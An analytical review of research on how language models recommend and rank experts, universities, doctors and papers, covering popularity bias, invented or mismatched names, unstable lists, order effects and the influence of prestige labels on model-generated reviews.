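Li and Shi found some evidence that models judge by something close to fame when asked about something else. They asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two people or things they knew more about, then ranked the names using a version of the Bradley–Terry model. The three models' rankings had correlations of about 0.9 with one another. Each ranking also had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76 with how many of the 36 models in the main study knew each name. But among the names a model knew, its ranking had almost no relation to how well it had described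 them. This last result is partly due to noise, because Li and Shi judged only one description per name and some reference answers were harder to match than others.

If models treat questions about expertise in the same way, agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. When three companies' models give a user the same five names, all three may reflect the same reputations, like Goldman's experts who repeat one another.

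### Popular wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions have correct answers, so they can show whether popularity leads a model into error. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) used 12,210 of them in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They changed only the wrong options and measured the popularity of those options by Wikipedia page views. In one example, the correct answer was Marie de' Medici, but a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois.

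Each question had six versions. The baseline used random wrong options. In the "trap" version, all three wrong options were more popular than the correct answer, and in the "reverse" version they were less popular. Two other versions used different mixtures of popular options, and in the last version the correct answer was "none of the above".

In the trap version, the correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular option averaged −0.88 across 22 downloadable models. This strong correlation follows largely from the design, because every wrong option was more popular than the right one, so any mistake meant choosing a more popular option.

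Accuracy is a fairer test, and it barely changed. The 22 models averaged 42.5% in the baseline version, 43.8% in the trap version and 43.3% in the reverse version. Abdallah and colleagues point out that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out, which might hide a real tendency for models to choose them. When they could not build a reverse version, they reused the baseline, which makes the comparison less clear.

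Abdallah and colleagues' other controls are less conclusive than they look. Five models first answered the questions without options. On the questions they got right, they scored only 52% in the trap version. The options evidently led them to abandon answers they could produce unaided, but popularity may not be the reason, because the paper gives no matching figure for random options. Abdallah and colleagues also found that 29% of mistakes in the trap version were on questions that the same model answered correctly in the reverse version. But average accuracy was about the same in both versions, so roughly as many answers must have changed in the other direction.

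When "none of the above" was correct, models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular of the three names 34% of the time. If they had split their other answers evenly among the names, each would have received about 30%, so the main problem was failing to reject all three names rather than favoring the most popular one.

The stronger evidence comes from more capable models, which Abdallah and colleagues tested on 874 of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 65.1% in the baseline, 58.7% in the trap and 67.3% in the reverse version. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6%. Popular wrong options lowered these models' scores by six or seven points from the baseline. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

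Abdallah and colleagues also designed a correction called PopDebias. It lowers the probability a model gives to popular options, by an amount estimated from a small set of questions with known answers. In the trap version it raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8%, but a penalty on popularity is bound to help when the correct answer is always the least popular option. The 7-point gain in the baseline is more informative, and accuracy in the reverse version did not fall. Warning the models that popular options might be wrong had little effect.

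The same correction would be hard to apply to rankings of experts, because someone would have to decide how much of each person's popularity is undeserved, and there is no set of correct rankings to estimate that from.

### Separating fame from expertise

Even if model rankings mostly measure fame, they could still be informative, because good work attracts attention and fame, like prestige, can be a useful sign of quality. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024) argue in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* that a system may recommend popular films more often if those films really are more relevant to the user. Their recommender based on a language model showed less popularity bias than standard systems, relative to the popularity of what each user had already watched. So a model that has read more about famous films need not recommend too many of them. But that recommender had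 a record of each user's taste, whereas a request that only asks for the leading experts gives the model no comparable information about their work.

The reply works best when the task is to tell established specialists from people with no standing in a field. It is less convincing when the task is to pick the top five, because all the serious candidates may have done excellent work. Accidents such as a distinctive surname or a popular piece of software could then easily decide who comes first.

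Showing that a model agrees with experts would not settle the matter either. Suppose that experts who have read the work carefully produce a ranking, and that its correlation with exposure is 0.6. The model's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with exposure. Even if the model had no other information about expertise, its agreement with the experts would be about 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If the measured agreement is 0.60, the partial correlation, which removes the part that exposure explains, is

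(0.60 − 0.48) / (√(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.12 / 0.48 = 0.25.

The model's rankings would then contain some information about expertise beyond fame, but much less than a reader would infer from 0.60. Researchers could run this test with OLMo, because they can count the mentions in its training data. It would be harder to get expert judgements that fame had not already influenced.

An easier test would be to choose pairs of people in which specialists agree that the less famous person knows more, then ask a model separately which person is more famous and which is the greater expert. If the model kept choosing the more famous person in answer to both questions, it would be hard to argue that its rankings measure expertise.

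The most direct test would be to change the training text. Researchers could invent a group of scientists, describe equally good work by each, and train a small model on text that mentions some of them ten times as often as others without adding any praise. If the model then ranked the frequently mentioned scientists higher, that would show that exposure alone can raise a ranking. Researchers could also keep the number of mentions equal and vary the quality of the work described. A model that still ranked the better scientists higher would have learned something about expertise, because fame could not explain the difference.

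## Whether the people named are real, fit the request and stay the same

A list of experts may include people who don't exist or who work in a different field, and a second request may produce completely different names. Researchers can check for these problems without knowing who the best experts are, by repeating the request many times and looking up the names in a publication database.

Barolo and colleagues did this for six models that anyone can download: four versions of Meta's Llama, Google's gemma2-9b and Mistral AI's mixtral-8x7b. All six came out between December 2023 and July 2024 and are well behind today's best models. The researchers asked for the top 5 or top 100 physicists, for experts in one of two subfields, for physicists active in the 1950s or the 2000s, for early-career or senior scientists, and for "statistical twins" of a named person. They checked the answers against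 the APS records, which list about 468,000 authors and end in 2020.

A later audit, *Whose Name Comes Up? III* by Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), covers 43 models and six disciplines: biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology and sociology. Its newest models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The researchers told each model to act as a PhD student seeking an advisor or a director seeking to hire, in one of five countries. They asked it in English, Spanish or German to name 1, 5 or 10 junior or senior professors in one of 12 subfields. Every model answered all 2,160 resulting prompts ten times, for 928,800 queries in all. The researchers then looked up the names in data on 6.7 million scholars from the search engine Semantic Scholar.

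### Whether the people exist

For most of the models Barolo and colleagues tested, over 80% of the names in the top-5, top-100, subfield and decade lists were real, meaning they belonged to physicists in the APS records. The models did worse where fewer people have written about the candidates. Depending on the model, 89% to 95% of names were real in condensed matter physics, compared with 32% to 90% in physics education research, a far smaller field.

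The gap between senior and early-career scientists was wider still. When Barolo and colleagues asked for senior physicists, at least 87% of each model's names were in the records. When they asked for early-career physicists, only 10% of llama3-70b's names were. Some of the missing names could belong to real physicists who first published after 2020, when the records end. That is unlikely to explain most of them, since 78% of llama3-8b's names were in the same records.

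Larger models invent fewer people. In Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' audit, 63% of the names from models with under 5 billion parameters matched a real researcher, compared with 86% for models with 50 to 200 billion. The figure was 85% for models with a reasoning mode, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and 69% for the others. The best current models are more capable than any in the audit, so inventing people is the failure most likely to have become less common.

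These figures may make the models look more accurate than they are, because the check accepts close matches and an invented but ordinary name may well resemble one of 6.7 million real ones.

The "twins" task shows what can happen when a request has no sensible answer. Barolo and colleagues asked models to name physicists who were statistical twins of famous physicists, randomly chosen physicists, politicians, television characters and people with made-up names. When they asked for a physicist twin of Kamala Harris, only gemma2-9b declined and asked for a clearer definition of "twin". Llama3.1-70b named women of colour in influential positions in physics. For each of two made-up names, it named more than 60 different real physicists over the month. Requests without a sensible answer also produced more names that matched no one.

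A user may well ask for the ten leading experts on a question that only three people study, though few will ask for the twin of a television character. A model that rarely declines requests will probably name ten people anyway.

### Whether they fit the request

Models can name real people who don't fit the request. All the physicists llama3-8b named for the 1950s were real, but only 27% were active in that decade. The best model for the 1950s, gemma2-9b, reached 70%. Only three models gave usable lists for the 2000s, and between 30% and 67% of the physicists each one named were active then.

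The models had more trouble with seniority, and their averages of around 50% don't show most of what went wrong. Barolo and colleagues counted a career of up to ten years as early, and measured its length both as the time between a person's first and last papers and as the time since the first paper. A physicist who published for five years in the 1970s and then left the field would still count as early-career by the first measure. The table shows how the models did when asked for early-career scientists.

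| Model | In the APS records | Published for ten years or less | First paper within the past ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3-8b | 78% | 68% | 10% |
| llama3.1-70b | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| llama3.1-8b | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| mixtral-8x7b | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| llama3-70b | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is closer to what a user would mean, and almost none of the people named qualify under it. Llama3-8b looks good in the middle column mainly because it named people whose short careers began long ago. It may have invented some names that happened to match such people, who are often obscure. For senior scientists, 72% to 90% of names fitted when the researchers counted from the first paper.

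Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found the same lean toward senior researchers with newer models and more fields. Among names that matched a real researcher, 93% had the right seniority when the request was for senior professors and 57% when it was for junior ones. The models gave real names about equally often in both cases, but when asked for junior professors they often named people who were too senior.

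The number of names requested had the largest effect on whether the people named worked in the right field. Of the names that matched a real researcher, 99% were in the right field when the model was asked for one name, 63% when it was asked for five and 50% when it was asked for ten. With the rest of the prompt held constant, going from one name to ten lowered field accuracy by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A plausible reason is that a model first names the people it has the most information about, and has to fill a longer list with people it has less information about.

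The 99% looks too high, however. When asked for a single name, the models also scored 99% for seniority and 100% for country, although half of those requests were for junior professors, on which they did much worse overall. A list of one name can score only 0% or 100%, so if lists with no correct match were somehow left out of the average, single names would score close to 100% however bad the models were. This is only a guess, but it makes the drop from five names to ten more reliable evidence than the drop from one.

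The field check also misses some correct answers. In a sample of 38 names that two people checked by hand, it never accepted a wrong field but recognised only half of the right ones. Judging by the published accuracy, that was two out of four, far too few to estimate how often the check misses a correct field.

Requests with several conditions were the hardest. When Barolo and colleagues asked models for an expert and a paper by that person in the right subfield, the best model got everything right for 28% of its names in condensed matter physics. In physics education research, no model got above 1%.

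### The model, the question and the asker

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues estimated how much the model, the wording of the question and the details users give about themselves each contribute to a poor list. They assumed that each factor raises or lowers a score by a fixed amount, then compared those amounts.

Suppose 100% of model A's names are in the right field when it gives one name and 60% when it gives ten, while model B scores 90% and 50%. The average is 75%. List length moves the scores 20 points above or below it, and the choice of model moves them 5 points. The method squares these numbers, giving 400 and 25, so list length accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variation, and the model for 6%. Real scores aren't this regular, so part of the variation stays unexplained. The researchers also subtracted what each factor would appear to explain by chance, which matters when one factor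 has 43 values.

| Score | Model | List length | Seniority requested | Field and subfield | Asker's country | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person exists | 23% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 70% |
| Right field | 6% | 24% | 0% | 11% | 2% | 59% |
| Right seniority | 2% | 6% | 31% | 0% | 2% | 54% |
| Right country | 3% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| Same names when repeated | 25% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% | 69% |
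| Share of highly cited people | 3% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 6% | 88% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100%, partly because of rounding and partly because the factors overlap.)

The model matters most for whether the people exist and whether the names stay the same. Whether they fit the request depends much more on what the user asks for. The language of the prompt and the asker's role each explain less than 1% of every score, so a PhD student writing in Spanish should get lists of about the same quality as a director writing in English.

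At least half of the variation in every row is unexplained. Some of it is chance, since the same prompt can produce a good list once and a bad one the next. Some probably comes from combinations of factors that the method doesn't account for, such as a model that is weak in sociology but strong everywhere else. A factor with a small share in the table could therefore still matter a lot to a particular user.

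Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that stronger models do not substantially change who gets recommended. Their evidence is the mix of genders, ethnicities and countries on the lists and how much the people listed had published, so two models could name entirely different people and still score the same. A user who switches to a better model will probably get a similar kind of person, but not necessarily the same people.

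The effect of the asker's country is partly reasonable. The prompt told the model that it was, for example, a PhD student seeking an advisor in Ecuador, which sounds like a request for an advisor who works there. The researchers also counted only people working in the requested country as correct, and 92% of the real people on lists for Japan met that standard, compared with 74% for Germany and 45% for Ecuador.

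The asker's country also affected whether the suggested advisors existed, which is harder to defend because no asker benefits from an invented name. The share of names that matched a real researcher was 84% for askers in Japan but only 57% for askers in South Africa.

### Asking again

The models varied in how consistently they named the same people, even though Barolo and colleagues ran them at temperature zero and told them to aim for consistent output. Mixtral-8x7b returned identical sets of names throughout the month, as did gemma2-9b when it answered. The average overlap between two answers to the same prompt was between 0.83 and 0.91 for three of the Llama models, but 0.30 for llama3.1-70b.

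Answers to requests for the top five physicists were among the most stable, but llama3.1-70b still named 16 different people over the month. Anyone who asked it once would have seen at most five of them, with no sign that it might have named the others.

Mixtral-8x7b's list for physics education research never changed, but it repeated people so often that fewer than half of the entries were distinct names, and only 32% of the names were in the records.

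The lists changed far more in the larger audit. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.12 for single names, 0.07 for lists of five and 0.05 for lists of ten. Two lists of ten that share one name contain 19 different names, which gives an overlap of 1/19, or about 0.05, so two answers to the same prompt for ten names typically had about one person in common. Across all list lengths, the most consistent model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small, averaged 0.41, compared with 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.08 for GPT-4.1.

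The two audits are hard to compare on this point. The temperature setting probably explains some of the difference between their results, but they also asked different questions. A request for the five most influential physicists has a few obvious answers, while dozens of people might equally suit a request for ten junior professors of topology in Canada. A list that changes is less of a fault in the second case, provided that nobody reads it as a ranking.

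AI recommendations of consumer products vary in much the same way. Rand Fishkin of SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, a startup that tracks AI answers, had hundreds of volunteers run 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, 2,961 times in all. News reports mostly mention prompts about products such as headphones, but the prompts also covered cancer hospitals and digital marketing consultants. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI would return the same list twice was below 1 in 100.

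That may be less bad than it sounds, because one changed name is enough to make two lists different. The study's other, more useful conclusion, as Search Engine Land reports it, is that positions on the lists are so unstable that they mean almost nothing, but how often a name appears across many runs may still carry some information. O'Donnell's company may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is also what one would expect if a model draws a slightly different few names from a large pool of candidates each time.

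Measuring how often a name appears takes many runs. Suppose a hospital appears in half of the lists a model would produce. If a user asks ten times, the hospital will appear two to eight times in about 98% of cases. Ten runs can therefore separate a name that nearly always appears from one that hardly ever does, but not much else. If the user asks 100 times, the hospital will appear 40 to 60 times in about 96% of cases. Fishkin lists the number of runs needed as an open question.

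### Who appears on the lists

The physicists that models named in Barolo and colleagues' study were mostly prominent. Those in the top-five lists were, on average, at the 91st percentile of APS authors for citations and had published for 34 years. Nobel laureates make up about 0.03% of the academic population by the researchers' estimate, but almost half of gemma2-9b's recommendations. For most of the other models the share was under 10%, which is still far above chance. Gemma2-9b's figure is based on only 14 different physicists who could be matched to the records, because the model refused so many requests.

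A random sample of physicists is the wrong comparison for some of these lists. The APS records include everyone who published one paper and then left the field, so a list of leading physicists should contain a higher share of laureates than a random sample does. Prominent names are better evidence of a bias towards them when the request didn't call for prominence. When asked for early-career scientists, llama3-70b gave names that averaged above the 99th percentile for citations, although only one name in ten was in the records.

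Newer results suggest that the wording of the request accounts for much of the skew towards prominent people. In Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues' audit, about 30% of the people recommended were in the top third of researchers by citations, which is roughly what a random draw would give. The share among real people would be somewhat higher if the total included names that matched nobody. The prompts in this audit asked for a junior or senior professor with "impactful research" in a subfield, while those in the physics audit asked for "leading scientists". Models may recommend famous people mainly when the wording suggests prominence, as a request for the leading experts does.

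The physicists on a list also often came from the same countries, especially in the top fives and on lists from the smaller models. Barolo and colleagues suggest that smaller models may contain information about fewer people, or that the lists may reflect the APS records, in which a few countries dominate, above all the United States.

The lists roughly matched the records on gender, though they included somewhat more men. In the top fives, however, four of the six models named only men. All six models named fewer people with Asian names, and more with White names, than the APS records would predict. Barolo and colleagues used software that guesses these categories from names. In a test, it identified 99% of the Asian names but only 65% of the White ones, so the true shares are uncertain, although the same software classified both the lists and the records. Li found that models also recognise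 researchers with common East Asian names less often than others with similar citation counts, which could produce a gap like this one.

The lists also vary with the asker's country. Askers in Japan got the least ethnically diverse lists and the most prominent people. About 40% of the people named to them were in the top third by citations, compared with 19% for askers in Ecuador. Most researchers in Japan have Japanese names, so the lack of diversity is largely what a local search should produce. The prominence is more surprising, but Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that databases may merge several people with the same romanised name into one very productive scholar.

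### What these checks leave out

A list could pass every one of these tests and still be a poor ranking. Suppose a model always answers a request for five senior condensed matter physicists with the same five people, picked at random from the thousands who qualify. The list would score 100% on every test, because the people are real, their field and seniority are right, and the answer never changes. Reversing the order would not lower any of the scores, and neither would leaving out better physicists.

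Barolo and colleagues' stricter checks did not cover the top-5 and top-100 lists, so the request most like "who are the leading experts?" is the one they tested least. The remaining evidence is coarse, as the citation percentiles show. About 42,000 APS authors rank above someone at the 91st percentile, and nearly 4,700 rank above someone at the 99th, so a list of prominent physicists could easily miss the best five.

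The audits do provide a way to rule lists out. If half the people on a list work in another field, a reader can reject the list without checking how it ranks them.

### Universities and doctors

For *Where Should I Study?* (2025), Shailya, Mishra and colleagues collected more than 25,000 university recommendations from three small, downloadable models. The recommendations were for 360 invented students who differed in gender, nationality and economic status. All three models favoured universities in the Global North and kept repeating the same ones. Llama-3.1-8B recommended the widest range, covering 481 universities in 58 countries.

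Models may favour elite universities more strongly than they favour famous scientists. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Gupta and Ranjan in which 72% of the universities that models suggested were top-ranked ones, which enrol under 9% of students. Enrolment is a poor guide to what the models should have suggested, because a student who asks where to study presumably wants a good university, and the good ones may be small. The figure is a better argument against the advice if the student has little chance of getting in or cannot afford the fees.

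In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) used invented family doctors to avoid the problem of judging real ones. They gave seven models (gpt-4o-mini and six small downloadable models) sets of five profiles and asked which doctor a patient should choose. They randomly varied ratings, fees, years in practice and other details to measure the effect of each.

Raising a doctor's patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of a recommendation by 31 percentage points. Raising the fee from $90 to $190 lowered it by 20 points. So these models relied heavily on reputation, though they had little other evidence of quality, since every doctor was board-certified and the profiles didn't describe clinical results. Doctors whose names suggested a woman were 2.5 points more likely to be recommended than those with men's names, and doctors with Black, Hispanic and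 South Asian names were 1.3 to 2.9 points more likely than those with White names.

The doctor listed first in the prompt also had an advantage equivalent to charging $11 less, although position carries no information about a doctor. At 20 percentage points per $100, that is about 2 points, nearly as much as the effect of a woman's name.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a similar advantage for applicants listed first in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent five models 40,726 requests in which the applications differed only in the applicant's name, and being listed first helped as much as any demographic difference they measured. They were following up an earlier benchmark in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In the new tests, the advantage in ratings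 was about half as large, and any penalty in hiring rankings was smaller than in the benchmark.

Neither study tested lists of scholars, but a user who asks a model to rank a list of candidates could meet the same problem. To check, the user can paste the names in reverse order into a new conversation and see whether the same person still comes first.

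## Whether prestige labels change the verdict on identical work

A prestige label such as a university or journal can be evidence of quality, unlike a person's place in a list, so a model that responds to the label isn't necessarily making a mistake. Researchers have measured the effect of these labels with counterfactual audits, most of which concern papers rather than people.

### Swapping the labels on papers

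Jinadu and colleagues audited which computer science papers language models recommend. They collected 1,250 papers on 25 topics, wrote ten research questions for each topic, and matched each of the 250 questions with ten candidate papers. Three of the ten had high standing, three had middling standing, two had low standing, and two were recent. Eight models each recommended one paper per question. Five were small downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were frontier commercial models that newer ones have since overtaken.

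Every model received each set of papers in three versions, with the same titles, abstracts and order but different labels. The original version had accurate labels. The swapped version exchanged the labels of papers of high and low standing. The inflated version gave papers of middling standing author h-indices of 50 to 80, three to five times as many citations, and elite universities and venues.

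One question was which techniques improve sentiment analysis (the automatic detection of opinions in text) for product reviews with conflicting opinions. These are three of its ten candidates.

| Paper | Labels | Venue | Citations | Highest author h-index | Prestige score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT post-training for aspect-based sentiment analysis | Original | NAACL, a leading conference | 767 | 167 | 0.912 |
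| | Swapped | A minor engineering venue | 60 | 7 | 0.157 |
| Deep learning and BERT for sentiment | Original | A minor engineering venue | 60 | 7 | 0.157 |
| | Swapped | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.912 |
| Compound aspect-based sentiment analysis | Original | EMNLP, a leading conference | 22 | 4 | 0.373 |
| | Inflated | EMNLP | 110 | 77 | 0.737 |

The prestige score combines all the labels into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model recommends the post-training paper at first and the deep-learning paper after the labels are swapped. Neither text has changed, so the model has either followed the labels or picked differently by chance.

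Swapping the labels changed 39.2% of recommendations, and inflating them changed 21.7%. Both averages include prompts that told the models to ignore prestige. With a neutral prompt, swapping changed 44.2%. The last column of the next table compares how often each model chose a paper with inflated labels with how often a random pick would.

| Model | Changed after swapping | Changed after inflation | Inflated papers chosen, relative to chance |
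|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

The topic mattered nearly as much as the model. Swapping the labels changed 15.7% of recommendations on attention mechanisms and 57.8% on text summarisation. Perhaps the questions on attention mechanisms more often had one obvious answer among the ten papers, so the labels had less influence. Nobody rated how well each paper answered its question, so a changed recommendation could be for a worse paper or an equally good one.

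### How many of the changes the labels caused

Some of these changes may have been random. Jinadu and colleagues ran each prompt only once, at the models' default settings, which usually leave some randomness in the answer, and they never repeated a prompt with its labels unchanged. Randomness alone can produce a high flip rate. If a model picks its favourite paper 70% of the time and each of two others 15% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in

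1 − (0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15²) = 46.5%

of cases.

Their results still allow a rough estimate of the labels' effect. The next table groups the recommended papers by their real standing, regardless of the labels they carried.

| Real standing of the paper | Picks with original labels | Picks with inflated labels | Picks with swapped labels | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 52.1% | 49.1% | 32.5% | 30% |
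| Middling | 20.8% | 22.8% | 29.0% | 30% |
| Low | 11.8% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 20% |
| Recent | 15.3% | 16.1% | 18.3% | 20% |

The share of picks going to papers of high standing fell by 19.6 percentage points when those papers carried weaker labels. If the models had ignored the labels and varied only at random, each group's share would have stayed about the same, so the labels must have changed about one pick in five. The true figure is probably higher, because the table doesn't show moves within a group or moves between groups that cancel out.

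The inflated prompts provide a second estimate, since their answers contain the same kind of randomness. Even if every change after inflation was random, swapping changed another 17.5% of picks. The same subtraction gives about 10% for gpt-5.4 and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B. So 39.2% overstates the labels' effect, but about half of it is hard to explain any other way.

The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are the least reliable. Jinadu and colleagues' program took the first number from 1 to 10 in each reply as the model's recommendation. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the first number may refer to a paper it later rejected.

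Only 40.9% of the changes after swapping went to a paper with a higher prestige score, compared with 68.2% after inflation. This seems puzzling at first, because a model that follows prestige should move to higher-prestige papers in both cases.

Whether a switch counts as a move up depends on whether one uses the abandoned paper's score from before or after the swap. Suppose a model first picks a paper with a score of 0.9, the swap cuts that score to 0.2, and the model moves to a paper with a score of 0.6. The move is up from 0.2 but down from 0.9. Jinadu and colleagues' definition could mean either score. The old score seems more likely, because the models mostly left papers whose labels had just got worse, and most of those moves would count as upward by the new scores. If so, the 40.9% is no evidence that the models ignored prestige.

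It would also make the 68.2% less impressive, because inflation raises some scores and lowers none, so even a model that picked at random would seem to move upwards more than half the time. When Jinadu and colleagues measured prestige by citations alone, the figure fell to 51.4%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The evidence that inflated labels attract recommendations is weak. Models chose inflated papers 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times the 25.6% expected by chance. The two most resistant models, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6, chose them less often than chance. The 25.6% chance level implies two or three inflated papers in each set, although the main text describes one.

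The inflated papers should be compared with the same papers before inflation, not with chance, but Jinadu and colleagues don't report how often models chose them then. With their original labels, middling papers received 20.8% of the picks for 30% of the places, or about 0.69 times what chance would give them. A paper that rose from that rate to 0.92 would have gained a good deal from its new labels. The figures also conflict, because the inflated papers supposedly had middling standing, yet received more picks than all the middling papers put together. The swapping results are much better evidence that labels matter.

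### Scores from simulated reviewers

A recommendation requires choosing between papers, whereas a peer reviewer usually judges one at a time. In an early test of language models as reviewers, *Are We There Yet?* (Ye, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o review 500 machine-learning papers, then review them again with the listed authors replaced by three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun). The share of papers rated positively rose from 36.8% to 41.2%, or by about 22 papers. Listing a famous university or company as the affiliation had similar effects.

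*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer papers and far more repetition. The study took ten articles from the journal PNAS and attributed them to invented authors, each with one of 40 names and one of four universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states. GPT-4o mini judged each article as an editor and as a reviewer. The study collected 402,500 responses, using five prompts, 50 repetitions of every combination and a small set of anonymous submissions.

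At first, GPT-4o mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten articles. Howell and colleagues attribute this to earlier versions and press coverage of the articles in its training data, and they altered the titles and abstracts until it no longer could. Otherwise, the model might have judged the real authors' reputations along with the invented ones.

Listing a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. For a paper that would otherwise get 80 out of 100, that is less than one point. The reviewer also recommended rejection slightly more often, 7.2% of the time instead of 6.7%, though this difference was only just statistically significant. The editor's decisions to reject a paper without review barely changed. It rejected 10% of submissions, all of them in biology, which suggests that it turned down the same one of the ten papers almost every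 time, whoever the author was.

Naming an author mattered more than where the author worked. The reviewer recommended rejecting 8.2% of anonymous papers. The rate was about 1.7 percentage points lower for authors at Harvard or Stanford and about 1.2 points lower for authors at the other two universities. Naming an author therefore apparently helped even when the university was little known.

The many repetitions make these averages precise for the ten papers and four universities tested, but they can't show how other papers would fare. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker submissions, because a strong journal had already accepted all ten papers and few were close to rejection. They consider the penalty a bias, arguing that a label carries no information about papers with identical text. But a model given one submission at a time has no information that the texts are identical,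 and an uncertain judge can have some reason to consider the label.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, reports no effect of affiliation. He gave two large downloadable models 165 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and averaged three runs for each. Qwen2.5-VL's mean score was 7.44 out of 10 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with modest ones. Pixtral-Large's mean scores were 7.13 and 7.08.

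These differences are about 0.8% and 0.7%, almost the same size as the ones Howell and colleagues found. The two studies' conclusions differ more on whether the effect is distinguishable from zero than on its size, and a nonzero effect is much easier to establish with 402,500 responses than with the 9,900 reviews that Alharbi generated.

Alharbi's models were also poor judges of the papers. Given only the text, they gave clear rejections, borderline papers and clear acceptances average scores between 7.0 and 7.2, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. A model that gives nearly every paper a 7 can look fair because its scores hardly respond to anything. Alharbi also invented the low-prestige universities, so the models could not have learned bad reputations for them.

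### Small differences that mostly point the same way

Average scores can hide how consistently a model favours one group. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of the same paper under different labels. The researchers gave nine models the full text of 252 ICLR submissions, half accepted and half rejected, and attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. The models always gave their most probable rating, so random sampling shouldn't explain the differences.

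Most comparisons were ties. Llama 3.1 70B gave accepted papers the same rating in 97.2% of comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, at the other extreme, gave the higher rating to the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the weaker one in 7.4%. When the ratings differed, all nine models favoured the stronger universities, in 64.5% to 94.2% of cases.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an average rating from the probability that a model assigned to each possible number. In comparisons of accepted papers, Ministral 8B favoured the stronger university 68.6% of the time on this measure, but only 4.3% of the time when it gave a whole number. They call this a hidden bias, but the measure counts even a hundredth of a point as favouring a university, so it shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a large one.

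Small differences can still decide borderline cases. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a pass mark for four of the models and checked which papers crossed it when the paper listed an author. When the author was at a weaker university rather than a stronger one, papers that the conference had accepted fell below the mark 4 to 7 percentage points more often, and papers that it had rejected rose above the mark 2 to 6 points less often.

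The labels in this study differed in more than prestige, so some of the gap could come from the author's name or the university's country. The researchers matched names to countries, and the weaker universities included some in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Vietnam and Zimbabwe, while the stronger ones were in the United States, Europe and China. The University of Rostock, in Germany, often did best among the weaker universities, which fits this explanation, though it may also appear more often in the models' training data.

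*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested whether famous names and invented CVs changed how four models scored abstracts. The abstracts came from five fields, and the models scored them on ten criteria, such as clarity and originality. Weak CVs lowered the scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The models ran at temperature zero, and a second run gave identical results.

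That rules out random sampling, but not the effect of selecting abstracts by their initial scores. Many abstracts already had top marks, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for gains among the lowest-scoring tenth and for losses among the highest-scoring tenth. Almost any change to a prompt will shift some scores up and others down, so the lowest scores will tend to rise and the highest will tend to fall even if the added text has nothing to do with prestige. Testing an irrelevant addition, such as an author's postal address, would have shown how much of the effect this tendency explains.

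Another weakness of the famous-name test is that it compared abstracts under a famous name with abstracts under no name. An ordinary name might have raised the scores too, since Howell and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini judged papers more favourably when they had any named author. The smallest model in Sajeva and Merialdo's study, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected by author information overall. They suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they have learned more about authors and institutions, but four models are too few to establish that.

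### Which labels matter most

These studies seem to disagree about universities. Howell and colleagues call institutional prestige the dominant cue. Yet Jinadu and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.03 in their prestige score, against 0.35 for the venue. The full set of weights is:

| Label | Weight | Effect on the odds of a pick when the label rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | 0.35 | +24% |
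| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 | +18% |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 | +10% |
| Citations | 0.14 | +10% |
| University or company | 0.03 | −3% |

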